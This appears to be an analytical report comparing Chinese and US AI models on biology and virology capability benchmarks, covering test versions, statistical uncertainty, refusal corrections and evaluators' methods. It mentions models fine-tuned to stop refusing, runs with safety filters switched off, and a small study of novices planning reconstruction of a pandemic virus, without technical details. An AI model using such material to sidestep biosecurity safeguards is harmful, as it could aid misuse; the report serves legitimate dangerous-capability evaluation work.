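DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 have the same size and design, and differ mainly in that DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length. V3 answered 52 ProtocolQA questions correctly and R1 answered 83, a gain of 29 percentage points, or more than four standard errors. Without this gain, DeepSeek would have been behind GPT-4o on this test.

The table shows the gains for five models or pairs of models in the Shanghai study. In the first two rows, the developer trained an existing type of model to reason. In each of the other three, the tester turned on a single model's reasoning mode.

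| Comparison | Gain on ProtocolQA (points) | Gain on BioLP-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 28.8 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B to QwQ-32B | 21.3 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off to on | 16.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off to on | 23.2 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off to on | 10.2 | 2.3 |

Reasoning helped more on ProtocolQA than on BioLP-Bench in every case. Turning it on raised BioLP-Bench scores by at most about two standard errors, so those gains could be close to zero. Reasoning training seems to have helped more than the extra thinking time, since R1 and QwQ improved clearly on BioLP-Bench. A Qwen3 model with reasoning turned off has still had this training, which may be why turning reasoning on makes less difference.

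The gain from V3 to R1 may not come from reasoning alone, because DeepSeek released this version of V3 in March 2025 and this version of R1 in May, and may have improved other parts of its training in between. The Qwen3 comparison avoids this problem because both runs use the same weights, and its gains are smaller. A fair estimate is therefore that reasoning added 17 to 29 points to a Chinese model's ProtocolQA score in 2025.

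The lab ran Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning, which affects the comparison with R1. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 63.9%, about the same as the 63.0% Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored, also without reasoning. If reasoning had added ten points, as it did for Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored about 74%, and R1's lead would have shrunk to three questions.

Shanghai AI Lab says reasoning models consistently outperform their standard counterparts. This holds for the pairs in the table, but Claude Sonnet 4 achieved a high BioLP-Bench score without reasoning, within half a point of o4-mini's.

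### Cloning and DNA sequences

R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini all scored 45.5% on Cloning Scenarios, or 15 of the 33 problems. With so few problems, each score has a standard error of almost nine points, and the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 12. The tie is therefore compatible with a true gap of more than 20 points in either direction.

Shanghai AI Lab gave each model three attempts at each cloning problem and one at each question on its other tests. The extra attempts reduce random variation in a model's answers, but scores still depend on which 33 problems were chosen for the test. Other scores in the ranking also give reason to doubt it. Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's smallest model in the study, scored 33.3%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored 12.1%.

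SeqQA gives a clearer result. R1 scored 49.1%, against 62.7% for o4-mini, 62.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 57.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores suggest the test had about 600 questions, in which case R1 trailed o4-mini by nearly five standard errors. R1 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by nine points, so it trailed the OpenAI and Anthropic models but not every US model. Alibaba's models scored 41.0% or less.

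SeqQA scores also depend on whether a model has tools. Language models read text in chunks rather than single letters, so they often miscount positions in a DNA sequence that a short computer program would find exactly. LAB-Bench's SeqQA questions were designed for models with such programs, but the lab ran the test without them. Meta ran it with and without Python tools for handling sequences. A scientist using a Chinese model would normally have the same software as one using a US model, so the 13.6-point gap probably overstates the practical difference.

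LAB-Bench's three literature and database parts also give little evidence about the gap between Chinese and US models, because a model without search can only remember the source or guess. R1 scored almost the same as o4-mini on two of them, with 42.2% against 42.7% on LitQA2, which asks about findings in particular papers, and 30.6% against 28.1% on the database questions.

### Why ProtocolQA figures disagree

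At least three versions of ProtocolQA are in use, and the scores on them don't belong in one table.

| Version | Format | Expert baseline | Example of a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Lab | 108 multiple-choice questions | 79% | DeepSeek-R1-0528: 76.9% |
| Meta | multiple choice; Meta counts 82 questions | above all models tested | Qwen3-Coder: below experts |
| OpenAI | short written answers | 54% | GPT-5.3-Codex: 43.8% |

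OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, nine months after DeepSeek released R1-0528. The two models' scores can't be compared fairly, either directly or relative to experts, because the tasks and the experts were different. R1-0528 scored 33 points higher than GPT-5.3-Codex. It was two points below its experts, while GPT-5.3-Codex was ten points below its own. The only sound way to compare the models is to run both on the same version of the test, preferably the one without answer options.

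Meta's count of 82 ProtocolQA questions may be a mistake. Shanghai AI Lab's SuppQA scores all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 82, so Meta may have given the size of SuppQA instead. If Meta did use only 82 ProtocolQA questions, its scores would be noisier than the lab's, with a standard error of about five points at 70%.

Testers also treat the answers differently. Meta found that some models, including its own, occasionally gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong format, so it used another language model to extract the intended option before marking. A tester who skips this step marks those answers wrong. Meta also tried several sets of instructions for its models and reported the best result, whereas Shanghai AI Lab made little effort to get the best performance from models. Each of these choices can change a score by a few points, which is as much as R1's lead over Claude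 3.7 Sonnet.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols, troubleshooting laboratory work and answering open-ended questions. Its charts follow the best model at each date, so the finding is about the frontier as a whole and doesn't measure how far behind the Chinese models were.

### Open-weight and closed models

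Meta's May 2026 report adds little about that year's Chinese models, because all of its comparison models date from 2025. Qwen3-Coder is the only Chinese model in it. The other models are Meta's Code World Model, a programming model with 32 billion parameters, and two US open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b.

The report is more useful for judging whether Chinese models do worse on BioLP-Bench because Chinese developers are behind or because open-weight models are behind regardless of who makes them. Llama 4 Maverick scored 15.9% and Code World Model 17.7%, both close to the Qwen models in the Shanghai study. The best US open-weight score, gpt-oss-120b's 25.0%, is 3.4 points above QwQ's, a difference of only about one and a half standard errors before allowing for the different testers. All the closed US models in the Shanghai study except GPT-4o scored at least 28%. In mid-2025,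 the BioLP-Bench gap was therefore mainly between closed and open-weight models.

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, found something similar in a larger group of models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and covers cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of human control over AI. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found that open-weight and closed models were generally similar in capability and safety, although most of the strongest were closed. Biology was the one area where open-weight models scored notably lower.

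Most Chinese models on such a platform are open-weight, so this finding probably applies to them. But it is an average over a group that also includes US and European models, so it does not show how large the gap is for DeepSeek or Qwen in particular.

The same report shows that the best US models quickly improved on the July 2025 scores. Four models, including o4-mini, had passed the expert baseline on BioLP-Bench. Two, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, had passed the experts on Cloning Scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score on SeqQA, 71.5%, which was 22 points above R1's score in the Shanghai study. The two testers may have used different settings, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

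Ho and Berg note that public biology benchmarks have all saturated rapidly, including those designed to test practical laboratory skills. ProtocolQA fits this description, since R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already scored close to the experts in mid-2025. BioLP-Bench fits it less well because its expert baseline is low. A model could exceed that baseline while missing more than half of the planted errors, so the test still had plenty of room to separate stronger models.

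Concordia AI's platform also gives each model a risk index, which combines what the model can do with how well it refuses harmful requests. This makes the index harder to use for comparing knowledge. In biology and chemistry, the index rose sharply early on and then fell for DeepSeek and Qwen models, while it stayed low for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models. The fall may mean that newer DeepSeek and Qwen models refuse more often, and the low index of the US models does not mean that they know less biology.

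On 29 May, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced the platform's report for the first quarter of 2026, whose headline finding was that safeguards against misuse were improving. If this is true of Chinese models, some of them may now decline questions they would have answered in 2025, which would lower their test scores without any loss of knowledge. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and announced in its August update that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Both Chinese and US models could have contributed to this rise, so it does not show whether the gap between them grew or shrank.

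Shanghai AI Lab's February 2026 update covered five risk areas but not biology, so its July 2025 protocol scores remain its latest. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, released in November 2026, evaluated a much newer Chinese model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, but Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. To measure the protocol gap for models of this generation, a tester would need to run V4 Pro and a closed US model of similar age on BioLP-Bench, with the same scorer and with reasoning enabled for both.

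## Virology and pathogen troubleshooting tests

BioLP-Bench uses errors that its maker planted, while the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) draws on problems that virologists ran into in their own laboratories. In April 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on VCT, and OpenAI's o3, the strongest US model tested, scored 43.8%. In 2026, the best Chinese models came within about five points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on two related tests and scored slightly above it on a third. Some of these comparisons are misleading, though, because several US models refuse many of the questions.

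### How VCT works

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, made VCT with researchers from the Center for AI Safety and other institutions. According to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists with an average of almost six years of research experience contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the remaining 322 questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

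Each question describes an experiment and lists statements about what went wrong or what to do next (four to ten of them in the 2026 version). The model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With four statements there are 15 ways to select at least one, so a blind guess is right about 7% of the time, and with ten statements it is right 0.1% of the time. Guessing therefore adds little to a VCT score, but up to 25 points on WMDP.

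The same rule makes small differences in knowledge look large. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, and a question has six statements. Then

score ≈ *q*⁶

If errors on individual statements were independent, o3's score of 43.8% would correspond to judging about 87% of statements correctly, and R1's 38.6% to about 85%. o3's five-point lead would then come from a difference of only two points in accuracy per statement. This is only a rough guide, because a model that misunderstands the experiment will misjudge several statements at once.

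Question format strongly affected scores in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. Its Meta BioKnowledge Proxy test has 200 questions with one right answer and 100 with several, all about laboratory work on organisms that resemble dangerous ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 71.1% on the first set and 35.2% on the second, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5% and 42.2%. Both models scored about half as high on the second set, but the gap between them changed little, from 5.4 to 7.0 points.

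SecureBio's expert baseline of 22.1% seems very low for virologists answering questions in their own specialities. Each answer key is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying that consensus, while models trained on the whole literature are surprisingly good at it. It also found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the answer key. If some of those keys are wrong, even a perfect virologist would score below 100%.

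### DeepSeek's first score and the text-only subset

eWeek, a technology news site, listed the scores from the original study in April 2025.

| Model | VCT (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 |
| o4-mini | 37.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6 |
| Human virologists | 22.1 |

R1 appears to be in second place, but it cannot read images, so it could not have attempted 221 of the 322 questions properly. Evaluators handle this by scoring such models on the 101 text-only questions. eWeek doesn't mention which questions R1 answered, but the score itself points to the subset. Getting 39 of 101 questions right gives 38.6%, and no whole number of questions out of 322 rounds to that figure. (An average over several runs could still produce it.)

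If R1 did answer only 101 questions, its score has a standard error of 4.8 points. The standard error of the difference between R1 and o3 is then about 5.6 points, so o3's 5.2-point lead could easily be due to chance. R1 would also have skipped the image questions that o3 answered. Skipping them probably helps a model more than it would help a person. On the 2026 version of VCT, experts scored 21.1% on the text-only questions, close to their 22.1% on the original full test, so people don't seem to find the text questions much easier. A US model that reads gels or microscope pictures badly loses marks on questions that R1 never saw. We can therefore conclude very little from R1's one-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

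The text-only score is the better measure of what R1 knew about virology, but the full test would matter more to a scientist with a photograph of a failed experiment. If the image questions count as wrong, R1's 39 correct answers are 12% of the full test's 322 questions, well below the experts' score.

### Open-weight models in 2025

OpenAI researchers trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible on biology before the company released the model's weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares that copy with o3 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 on four SecureBio tests.

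One test was the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with viruses that biosecurity experts consider especially worrying. Both use VCT's all-or-nothing marking. World-Class Biology (WCB) asks for written answers to questions that only a few specialists could answer. It had 70 questions at the time and later grew to 96.

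Averaged over the four tests, the specially trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing, which suggests that o3 led R1-0528 by a similar margin. This comparison used a "helpful-only" version of o3, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse, so refusals should have lowered its score very little. Wallace and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model no extra biology training, so the gap between it and gpt-oss partly reflects OpenAI's additional work. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so the study has no scores for them on these four tests.

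Wallace and colleagues ran three Chinese models on OpenAI's own tests, with mixed results. Kimi K2 was about level with the specially trained gpt-oss on multiple-choice questions about unwritten practical knowledge. R1-0528 was slightly behind gpt-oss on the written-answer version of ProtocolQA. On long written answers about biological threats, all three Chinese models were within the margin of error of gpt-oss.

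The exception was TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves and that were not available online. Both versions of gpt-oss, with and without the extra training, beat the competitors' models by a statistically significant margin, which has to be large with only 52 questions. The Chinese models may have done better on the other tests because they could have seen the source material in training. But OpenAI also designed and graded TroubleshootingBench, and nobody outside the company has repeated the comparison.

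Meta's report includes three of the same SecureBio tests, with 95% intervals.

| Test | Qwen3-Coder (%) | gpt-oss-120b (%) | Llama 4 Maverick (%) | Human experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 25.7 ± 8.0 | 40.7 ± 8.3 | 27.3 ± 7.4 | 22 |
| HPCT | 33.2 ± 8.7 | 48.1 ± 8.8 | 39.4 ± 8.6 | 31 |
| MBCT | 38.5 ± 6.8 | 47.4 ± 6.2 | 41.8 ± 6.7 | 33 |

Qwen3-Coder scored 15 points below gpt-oss on both VCT and HPCT. The intervals on those gaps are about 12 points either way, so both gaps are probably real but could be quite small. Qwen3-Coder scored about the same as Llama 4 Maverick, a US model that also has no reasoning setting, so its gap with gpt-oss may be due more to reasoning than to country of origin. Qwen3-Coder scored only slightly higher than the human experts on both tests.

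### The 2026 models

In November 2026, Reflection AI published the most useful scores for newer Chinese models. It ran 13 open-weight models, eight of them Chinese, on all four SecureBio tests three times each, at their highest reasoning setting and without tools.

SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with OpenAI's filter on biological content switched off. The table compares these scores with the best Chinese ones. The human figures come from SecureBio. For HPCT, MBCT and WCB, they are scores that SecureBio says exceed the average or median expert's, so a typical expert scored somewhat lower.

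| Test | Best Chinese model (%) | Other Chinese models (%) | Beam, US open-weight (%) | GPT-5.5 pre-release (%) | Human experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only (107 questions) | GLM-5.2: 56.4 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 52; Kimi K3 and K2.6: 50.5 | 52 | no comparable figure | 21.1 |
| HPCT (100) | GLM-5.2: 60.7 | Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: 60 | 61 | 64.7 | 31 |
| MBCT (200) | Kimi K3: 59.3 | Qwen 3.8 Max: 59; DeepSeek V4 Flash: 47.7 | 48.5 | 56.2 | 33 |
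| WCB (96) | Kimi K3: 47.9 | Qwen 3.8 Max: 43.4; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 38.2 | 37.9 | 53.2 | 14 |

GPT-5.5 led by 4.0 points on HPCT and 5.3 on WCB, and trailed Kimi K3 by 3.1 on MBCT. These gaps have standard errors of roughly 7, 7 and 5 points, so none is statistically significant. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's HPCT score as 64.7% ± 0.2, but that margin seems to cover only variation between repeated runs, not the larger uncertainty from using just 100 questions.

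Comparing the best of eight Chinese models with a single US model also favours the Chinese side. GPT-5.5 was no longer the strongest US model by November 2026, and the April test came before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Reflection AI used the July 2026 release of HPCT, which may differ from the version used to test GPT-5.5.

WCB scores also depend on the grader of the written answers. Reflection AI used a jury of three models, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2. A model may give higher marks to answers written in a style like its own, which could have helped Kimi K3. But GLM-5.3 scored only 37.5%, slightly below Beam, so the jury didn't favour every Chinese model.

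The two VCT scores come from different sets of questions, so GLM-5.2's higher score doesn't show that it knows more virology. GPT-5.5's 52.0% covers all 322 original questions, including those with images. GLM-5.2's 56.4% covers only the 107 text-only questions in a revised version from July 2026, which has 279 questions. If GPT-5.5 scored 50% on the original image questions, its score on the original text questions would be 56.4%, the same as GLM-5.2's. Models often read images less reliably than text, so a difference of that size is plausible.

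SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who took the VCT. Among the models it had tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. A year earlier, o3 had outperformed 94% of the virologists.

The open-weight models in Reflection AI's study scored similarly on virology. GLM-5.2's 5.9-point lead over Kimi K3 on VCT was less than one standard error, and one point separated the top five models on HPCT. The open-weight models differed more on WCB, where Kimi K3 was almost ten points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tests of rare specialist knowledge may separate models better than tests of practical troubleshooting. However, the 96 WCB questions belong to only 46 research scenarios, so the scores are less precise than they would be with 96 independent questions.

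A small study by Reflection AI suggests that scoring far above experts on these tests doesn't easily translate into help for novices. The company gave 20 people without a science background five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3. A specialist gave 17 of the 20 plans a score of zero, including eight of the ten written with Kimi K3, which scored 60% on HPCT. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 against the Beam group's 0.4, but one participant earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points, and the study is far too small to rank the two models.

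### Other virology figures

Several published numbers look like VCT scores but aren't directly comparable. LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, a page on a score-tracking site, lists 61.0% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, a model from the US company xAI. That is nine points above GPT-5.5's 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded for any model by April 2026. The page lists no other model and doesn't specify the question set or answer format. SecureBio's questions can also be asked in open-ended or other multiple-choice formats, and an easier format could account for the nine-point difference. The 61.0% score is not evidence of a wider US lead until someone tests Grok and the other models under the same conditions.

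OpenAI's reports use a different SecureBio test, Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 350 unpublished questions and an average human score of 40%, almost twice the VCT baseline. Wallace and colleagues describe VCT as an updated version of this test, but because the human scores differ, a model's score on one can't be used in place of its score on the other.

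The Center for AI Safety's AI Dashboard also uses VCT, but it takes questions that models should refuse and counts useful answers as a risk, according to *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. A model can therefore do well on the dashboard either by knowing little virology or by declining to answer.

SecureBio tests models from nine companies with identical settings and publishes the results on a dashboard. These results are much better for comparing countries than figures from separate reports.

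### Correcting for refusals

A tester can treat a refusal as a wrong answer or leave it out. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *c* of the remaining ones right, the two methods give

raw score = (1 − *r*) × *c*

refusal-corrected score = *c*

For a model that answers everything, the two are equal. For a cautious model they can differ by so much that the ranking reverses.

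WCB is the clearest example. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and had a refusal-corrected score of 57.2%. If refusals count as wrong answers, its raw score would be 0.84 × 57.2, or about 48%, nearly the same as Kimi K3's 47.9%. But on the questions it answered, GPT-5.4 scored about nine points higher than Kimi K3 did on the whole test. The same raw-score calculation lowers GPT-5.2 Pro's score from 63.2% to about 53%.

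Refusals lower raw scores more on HPCT, because it concerns dangerous pathogens. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions, and its refusal-corrected score was higher than GPT-5.5's 64.7%. If that corrected score was 65%, its raw score would be about 42%, which is 18 points below GLM-5.2's 60.7%. To match GLM-5.2, GPT-5.4 would have to get 93% of the questions it didn't refuse right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of HPCT, so its raw score would be below 10% even if every answer it gave was correct. That raw score would suggest that Opus 4 knew less about pathogens than a novice, but its refusal-corrected score from SecureBio is higher than GPT-5.5's.

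The corrected score assumes that the refused questions were no harder than the answered ones. A model probably refuses the questions that look most dangerous, which may also be the most specialised. If so, its corrected score is too high. Without refusals, GPT-5.4 would have scored between about 42%, if it got every refused question wrong, and about 77%, if it got them all right. GLM-5.2's score is in the middle of that range, so GPT-5.4's HPCT result can't show which model knows more. Opus 4's corrected score is almost meaningless because it is based on fewer than ten of the 100 questions and has a standard error of about 15 points.

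Testing a model with its safeguards removed avoids most of this guesswork. With its content filter off, GPT-5.5 refused none of VCT or MBCT, 0.1% of HPCT and 4.9% of WCB. Its scores are therefore much better evidence of what US models knew in spring 2026 than GPT-5.4's or Opus 4's, though an ordinary user of the public version might not get the same results.

Chinese models' scores seem to need less correction for refusals. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In Reflection AI's study, only three of the 13 models refused more than 36% of a separate set of high-risk biology requests, and all three were American: Beam, gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Muse Glimmer.

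Those requests are more openly hazardous than the test questions, so the effect on the scores was probably smaller. Of the four tests, Reflection AI counted refusals separately only on WCB, where Beam refused 4.9% of the questions. Excluding these raises Beam's score from 37.9% to 39.8%, still eight points below Kimi K3's raw score. On VCT, HPCT and MBCT, Reflection AI marked refusals as wrong without counting them, so those scores may slightly understate what Beam and gpt-oss-120b know.

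## Graduate-level and research-level science questions

Refusals distort scores less on general science questions than on virology questions. The most consistent scores come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. In July 2026, it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored four percentage points below the best US score on GPQA Diamond and 8.5 points below it on FrontierScience, a harder test made by OpenAI. Both tests contain far more physics and chemistry than biology, so they are weak evidence of biology knowledge.

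### What a GPQA Diamond score covers

Researchers at New York University released GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", in November 2023. "Google-proof" means the questions are meant to stay hard for someone who can search the web. GPQA's Diamond subset includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, which excludes many with faulty answer keys. Most skilled non-experts also had to get each question wrong, which excludes questions that a clever outsider could work out or look up.

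GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the test came out, and GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later, according to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). That paper gives the expert score as 70%, while Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for one version of the test, gives it as 65%. The 2026 models all scored above 85% in CAISI's runs, so neither expert score helps to compare them.

The Diamond subset has 93 chemistry questions, 86 physics questions and only 19 biology questions. GLM-5.2 missed 17 of the 198 questions, so its total score is consistent with anywhere from 2 to 19 correct answers in biology.

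Even a large gap in biology would be hard to see in the total score. If a US model answered 18 biology questions correctly and a Chinese model answered 13, their totals would differ by 2.5 points, less than one standard error for the difference between two models scoring around 90%. Chemistry makes up almost half of the subset, so the total is better evidence of chemistry ability than of biology ability, although a strong physics result can still offset a weak chemistry one.

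### CAISI's GPQA Diamond scores

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 tests, including GPQA, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reported that the gaps were largest in software engineering and cyberattacks, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model (*CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

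In December 2025, CAISI published GPQA scores for six of the seven models and for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table is labelled only "GPQA", but CAISI evidently used the 198-question Diamond subset, because nearly all the scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 198.

| Model | Developer's country | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | 86.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 83.8 |
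| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | China | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | China | 79.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | US | 78.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 72.6 |
| gpt-oss | US | 71.2 |

GPT-5 answered 11 more questions correctly than R1-0528 and six more than Kimi K2 Thinking. Those leads are about 1.5 and 0.9 standard errors, so chance could explain either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored slightly below R1-0528, which came out the same month. NIST called V3.1 the best DeepSeek model overall, but it answered four fewer GPQA Diamond questions correctly than R1-0528.

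The first DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, scored 14.3 points below GPT-5 on GPQA. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of general knowledge that CAISI also ran, it was only 2.3 points behind. R1 seems to have had most of GPT-5's factual knowledge but to have been worse at hard problems that take several steps. The May 2025 update to R1 closed more than half of the GPQA gap.

CAISI's two 2026 reports covered newer models, and each included GPQA Diamond and FrontierScience. The margins in the table are standard errors. Scores without margins are rounded figures from the May report.

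| Model | Developer's country | GPQA Diamond (%) | FrontierScience, olympiad part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 74.5 ± 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 91 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 79.5 ± 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (preview) | China | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 |
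| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 87 | 74 |

The size of the GPQA gap depends heavily on which US frontier model is used for comparison. GLM-5.2 answered eight fewer questions correctly than GPT-5.5, three fewer than Claude Mythos Preview and one more than Claude Opus 4.8. Its gap with GPT-5.5 was about 1.6 standard errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered ten fewer correctly than GPT-5.5, a gap of almost exactly two standard errors.

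Comparing the best Chinese and US scores in each of the four reports shows little change in percentage points.

| Report | Chinese model | US model | Gap (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | GPT-5 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

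The odds ratios are higher in 2026 because GPT-5.5 missed only nine questions, about half as many as GLM-5.2. The gap may be widening, but there were so few errors that the 95% interval on the July ratio runs from about 0.9 to 4.5, which includes every earlier ratio. The December figure probably understates the gap because GPT-5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model by then. GPT-5.2 scored 92% by OpenAI's own measurement a month after Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking.

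GPQA Diamond scores had also stopped reflecting some real improvements by then. Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.8 both scored 91%, although Opus 4.8 scored 7.5 points higher on FrontierScience. Some of the nine questions that GPT-5.5 still missed may have incorrect answer keys, in which case no model could score much higher.

### How CAISI ran the models

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models' weights and ran them on its own servers, and used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through their cloud services. CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro with its developer's recommended settings and at maximum reasoning effort, and tested the US models at their highest settings. It ran GLM-5.2 the same way as V4 Pro, but in a compressed version that stores each parameter less precisely, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users.

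A tester can easily make a downloaded model score worse than it should, for instance by cutting off long answers. To check for such mistakes, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's published GPQA Diamond scores before relying on its other results. If its set-up had handicapped the Chinese models, their GPQA scores should have come out lower than the published ones. The check matters because CAISI is part of a government department whose secretary announced in 2025 that American AI "dominates".

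CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the capability of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their external safety filters switched off, though the models could still refuse questions as they were trained to. The scores are therefore closer to what these models know than to what an ordinary user would get if a filter blocked a biology question.

### Two scores for the same DeepSeek model

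In Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 study, R1-0528 scored 69.7% on GPQA Diamond, 11.6 points (23 of 198 questions) below the 81.3% that CAISI measured. This gap would be 2.7 standard errors if the two testers had drawn separate sets of questions. They used the same questions, which removes much of the chance variation, so luck is an even less likely explanation.

The lab's own table gives another reason to doubt its 69.7% figure for R1. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which does not reason at length before answering, has exactly the same score. Turning reasoning on raised GPQA Diamond scores by 8.1 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 12.7 for Qwen3-8B and 14.7 for Qwen3-32B. R1 also scored 86.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 53.3% for V3. It seems unlikely that reasoning training helped so much in mathematics but not at all on questions that are mostly physics and chemistry.

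The V3 score looks plausible because it is two points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without reasoning, so the R1 score is probably the wrong one. For GPQA and other general tests, the lab used existing scores from the leaderboard of OpenCompass, an open-source testing platform, and ran the tests itself when there were none. The lab may have used the score of the January version of R1, which CAISI put at 72.6%, or copied V3's score into the wrong row.

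In the Shanghai study, o4-mini's eight-point lead over R1 on GPQA Diamond also depends on the doubtful 69.7% score for R1, so it is weak evidence that o4-mini was the stronger model. Its much larger lead on BioLP-Bench doesn't have this problem. Replacing 69.7% with CAISI's figure would put R1 3.5 points ahead on GPQA Diamond, but this would be unfair to o4-mini, which might also have scored higher in CAISI's testing.

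The Shanghai scores are still useful for assessing Alibaba's models, because CAISI's tables include no Qwen model. Qwen3-32B scored 68.2%, 9.6 points below o4-mini, a gap of a little over two standard errors. The gap between Chinese and US models mostly disappears among non-reasoning models of similar size. Qwen2.5-72B scored 52.0% and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 50.0%.

Testers also differ in how often they ask each question. Judging by its scores, CAISI seems to have asked most questions only once, while Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond* specifies five attempts at each of the 198 questions. As with the cloning problems, extra attempts reduce only the random variation in a model's answers.

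### FrontierScience

OpenAI built FrontierScience because leading models were scoring close to the maximum on multiple-choice science tests. Its olympiad part has short problems in the style of international school competitions, and its research part has tasks that should take a doctoral researcher at least three to five hours.

One sample biology problem in the olympiad part describes how two drugs change the length of the RNA that cells make from a gene, and the model must identify the process mainly responsible. The answer is the speed at which the cell's copying enzyme moves. Physics and chemistry answers are a number, a formula or a set of chemical structures, so a model can't guess from a list of options.

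Wang and colleagues recruited 42 former olympiad medallists and national coaches to write these problems. The competitions listed for their medals cover physics, chemistry and astronomy, but not biology. Biology also has fewer problems than physics or chemistry, because biology problems with one checkable answer are harder to write. Like GPQA Diamond, FrontierScience is therefore mainly a test of physics and chemistry.

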